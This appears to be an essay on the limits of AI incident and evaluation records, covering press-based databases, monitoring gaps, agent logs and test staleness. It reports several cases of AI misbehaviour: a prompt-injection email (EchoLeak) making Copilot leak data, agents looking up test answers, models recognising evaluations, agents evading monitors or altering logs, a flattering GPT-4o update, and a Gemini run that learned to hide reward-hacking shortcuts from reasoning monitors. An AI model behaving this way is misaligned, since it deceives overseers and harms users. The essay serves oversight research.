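People may learn less from AI records than from aviation or medical records, because an AI agent can do something wrong without anyone noticing, and its most recent tests may have been run on a version that no longer exists. People who argue over AI records assume that the records are worth having, whether they favour a custodian, secrecy, publication or company ownership.

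### What the press picks up

The two best-known public collections depend mostly on journalists. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. It had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit cases they have read about in the news, and human editors decide whether each submission describes a distinct incident. The database's operators tell users to treat it as a collection of "public incidents", not of everything known to have happened in the industry.

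The OECD's monitor relies more on software. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Of about 1,000 AI events each day, around ten remain after this filtering. The OECD doesn't independently check the articles.

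The monitor had 14,530 entries, about ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. More than a third were hazards, and some were probably duplicates. The software attaches articles to an event for only four days, so the monitor will probably list an investigation published a month later as a new event.

Both collections tend to miss harm that builds up slowly. For example, a credit-scoring model may penalise certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can easily tell, and journalists may never write about it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that a growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event anyone can report. None of the 1,331 includes a child's own account. Technical failures also get little coverage. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that the news favours emotional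 stories and measurable harm, so an agent that evades its monitoring and hurts nobody is unlikely to be reported.

A single entry can also represent one person or thousands. *A pragmatic classification framework* describes a search of the AI Incident Database for American users' conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Most of those cases presumably come from entries that summarise a wider problem, one of which is based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The increase is more likely to reflect a company publishing a number than chatbots becoming thousands of times more dangerous in a year.

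### Checking the press against California's crash reports

Self-driving cars allow a rare check on press-based records. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the cars' total mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which drew on 565 press reports from July 2014 to February 2025.

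The press was a poor guide to how many collisions happened each month. From 2019 onwards, the correlation between monthly incidents in the press-based database and officially recorded collisions was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised it to 0.20, which could still be chance. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although California recorded at least one collision in every month.

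Abraham and colleagues also borrowed a method from public health. Health officials who can't count cases precisely may still be able to tell whether a disease is rare, spreading quickly or constantly present. The researchers sorted each month into one of six such phases, once using the press-based incidents and once using the official collisions. The two classifications matched in 15.3% of months, compared with about 9.7% expected by chance.

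The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database, which includes incidents outside California and apparently some involving Teslas with a human driver in charge. Newspapers also can't be expected to report every minor collision. But an official who used the database's monthly counts to judge whether self-driving cars were becoming more dangerous would have learned almost nothing.

Neither set of reports includes the miles driven, which are needed to calculate an incident rate. The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while companies drove more, so the rate per million miles appeared to fall. But a trend that large would appear by chance about 27% of the time.

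Reading the press reports worked better than counting them. The researchers used the reports to pick out Waymo's arrival in California in 2016, the expansion of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. Two of these events corresponded to the riskiest period in the official data. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the researchers already knew what the official data showed. A proper test would use experts who hadn't seen that data.

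The same team studied 296 deepfake incidents. They used the popularity of eight free software projects as a rough measure of how many people could make deepfakes. After adjusting for that and for public interest, they found that the risk had jumped in March 2022, a year before the raw number of incidents surged. The result held up when they changed their assumptions, but it could still be wrong, and there is no official record of deepfake incidents, equivalent to California's collision reports, to check it against.

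### What automated monitors miss

A company's own records avoid the press's biases, but a person or an automated monitor at the company still has to notice the failure. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024, which included hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI cloud services, and automated monitors caught the rest. For Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%.

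The monitors for generative AI also raised more false alarms, 11.0% against 3.8%, and engineers took about 1.7 times as long to bring an incident under control. One reason is that Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. A monitor can easily detect a slow response but may miss a fluent answer that is wrong.

Most of these incidents were ordinary service failures, so the 38.3% doesn't measure the share of dangerous behaviour that monitors miss. Among the serious cases that Chen and colleagues studied closely, only 14.5% involved invalid output from a model. Nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, so the monitoring may have improved since. But a monitor built to detect outages and error messages would miss an agent that submits a form on the wrong website, because that causes neither. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system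 for detecting near misses in AI.

### What an investigator of an agent needs

Suppose an investigator wants to know why Claude filed 20 visa applications. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests looking for causes in how the developer built the system, the agent's circumstances, and the step that went wrong. At that step, the agent might have overlooked or misunderstood something, chosen a bad action, or carried out a good one badly.

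Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report should contain when an attacker compromises an agent. Their list adds the agent's memory and the chain of people or agents that passed the task along. Much of it would help with accidents too:

| What the developer keeps | What it could settle in the visa case |
|---|---|
| Every instruction, web page and response | Whether anything on the live site showed that the form was real |
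| The model's written reasoning | Whether it mistook the live form for the practice copy or knew the difference |
| Tool versions, permissions and errors | Why the practice copy failed to load, and why the browser could reach the live site |
| Whatever the agent read from or wrote to its memory | Whether a note from an earlier run sent it to the live site |
| Who assigned the task, and whose permissions the agent used | Whether a person or another agent had widened the task |
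| Changes to the model and the software around it | Why it filed one application in May and 19 in August |
| Access to the same model version and settings | Whether the failure happens again in a replay |

Some logs are complete but hard to use. A reader can't tell from the screen position of a click that an agent clicked "approve" unless the log also contains the page as it looked at the time. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that a compromised agent may alter its own logs, so the developer needs to store them where the agent can't change them.

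In 2025, researchers found a weakness, called EchoLeak, that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem and published an advisory. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that the public information doesn't settle whether Copilot mistook the email's hidden commands for the user's own or recognised that they weren't and followed them anyway. These failures probably need different repairs, and an outsider can't judge whether Microsoft chose the right one without Copilot's logs and reasoning.

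Investigators also need the logs to last. Pustozerova and colleagues think the AI Act's six-month minimum may be too short for attacks that build up gradually, such as one that starts with a few lines planted in an agent's memory. In 2025, Anthropic by default kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Some customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Customers' privacy is a good reason for these limits, but an investigator who starts after 30 days may find only what somebody has already flagged. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account.

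### How test results age

An evaluation record can be accurate at first but misleading a few months later. Suppose again that a coding agent used a password without permission in 14 of 200 test runs, or 7%. A reader needs to know whether that figure still applies.

A test result may no longer apply if the developer has changed the model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. Both versions were called GPT-4o, but a test of the earlier one would have revealed little about the flattery. Charnock and colleagues write that outsiders can't repeat a test unless they keep access to the same model after the developer replaces it.

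New tools can have the same effect. If the developer gives the coding agent a web browser, the agent may find passwords it couldn't reach before. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 agent trials for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), covering nine models and nine sets of tests. In the logs, they found agents that had searched for the test online instead of solving the task. An agent without web access can't do that, so the same score could mean different things with and without a browser.

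Sometimes the fault is in the test. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues showed that one popular test of customer service agents counted empty responses as successes. They also applied their guidelines to a hacking test and reduced its overestimate of performance by 33%. After such a correction, old scores can't be compared with new ones. Testers can rescore the old runs if they kept the transcripts, but they have to rerun the test if they kept only the percentage.

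#### When the model recognises the test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from ordinary use. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for humans.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate will be too low. Suppose the coding agent recognised 100 of its 200 runs as tests and never used the password in those. All 14 failures would then have come from the other 100 runs, and the rate in real use could be 14% instead of 7%. Needham and colleagues measured whether models could recognise tests, which doesn't establish that the models behaved differently as a result.

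The opposite mistake is also possible if the testers' instructions are wrong, as they were in Anthropic's hacking tests. A useful record therefore includes what the testers told the model and any sign in its reasoning that it thought it was being tested.

#### When the method is missing

Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before releasing Llama 4. The best of 27 scores reflects luck as well as ability, much as one successful trial in 20 can make a useless drug look effective. A reader who sees only the best score can't correct for the luck.

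Testers have a good reason to hide their questions, because developers could train models to answer them. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of developers, testers and customers in which testers withhold both the questions and how much each skill counts toward the score. The gap between test scores and customers' satisfaction narrowed on most tests but widened on a few. The simulation, which they offer as a source of ideas to test, can't settle how much secrecy is best. Testers can also hide the questions and still disclose the number of attempts and how they counted failures.

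For someone to make good use of an evaluation record in 2030, it would need to contain:

- the exact model version and settings, and whether anyone can still run it
- the tools, permissions and safeguards in place during the test
- the version of the test and its scoring rule
- the transcripts, so that others can rescore them
- the number of runs, including any that the developer left out of its published result
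- what the testers told the model, and any sign that it recognised the test
- who did the testing, how long they had and how much of the model they could examine

The last item matters most when a test finds nothing. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Failing to find a dangerous ability in five days is weaker evidence that the model lacks it than failing to find it in two months.

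### Six developers and a July outage

NASA can publish a pilot's report without a name because thousands of pilots fly similar planes into the same airports. There are far fewer frontier developers. Suppose six of them send reports to a custodian, which removes the company's name from one and publishes it. The report describes a coding agent that deleted a customer's files while recovering from an outage in July. Three of the six companies sell a coding agent, and only one of those had an outage that month, so anyone who remembers its customers complaining online can identify the company.

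Publishing only totals doesn't always hide what each company reported. If two companies reported 14 stray form submissions between them, the one that reported five can work out that the other reported nine.

A custodian could wait until a category has at least five reports before publishing an average, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that people can exploit such rules. A competitor could file four invented reports, wait for a real one, then multiply the average by five and subtract the invented figures to find the real one. The custodian could also add random noise to the totals, but this makes small totals unreliable. If the noise typically moves a figure by about three, a total of 2,000 is still useful, but a total of four might come out as one or seven.

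Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing free text with categories broad enough to hold several reports each. This protects companies better but can remove the lesson. "Tool failure" is a safe description of the visa case, but it wouldn't prompt another company's engineers to check what their agents do when a practice form won't load. The engineers would need that detail, but not the month or the product's name.

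In the July example, the outage was part of the cause, so the custodian can't leave it out entirely. The custodian could drop the month and say that the agent was recovering from an interruption, which could describe any of the three companies. Rivals with good contacts might still guess which one it was. A developer deciding whether to report should therefore probably value a limit on how others may use the report more than a promise of anonymity. Removing names still helps protect individual engineers, since each company employs many of them.

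### Google's accidental penalty

AI companies often have a model write out its reasoning before it answers, partly so that monitors can look for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty to this written reasoning. The penalty was for shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good score without doing the task properly, such as rigging a test instead of fixing the code.

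Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Monitoring only the reasoning would have suggested a great improvement. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

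Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, and the number rose by the same 26%, to 1,260. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have increased from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. The penalty would have made the model much less likely to mention its shortcuts without reducing how many it took.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which it hid the reasoning from the penalty. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which makes the penalty the likely cause. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

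The danger was already known. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites a 2025 experiment on OpenAI's models, in which penalising a model for reasoning about shortcuts could lead it to hide them. Google's account adds that a developer can apply such a penalty by accident. Engineers at another company could respond by checking which parts of a model's output each of their penalties covers.

It isn't clear that any of the reporting laws would have required Google to disclose this, since nobody was hurt and no system escaped its limits. Google could measure the effect only because it still had the records of an old training run and could use them to compare the model's solutions with its reasoning at different stages. A company that had kept only the final model and its score couldn't have done the same analysis.

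It is harder to show that anyone else learned from Google's account. After the near miss at Las Vegas, NASA could point to the procedures that the FAA had changed. There seems to be no public example yet of another developer finding the same mistake because of the account, and a company that quietly fixed one would have little reason to announce it.
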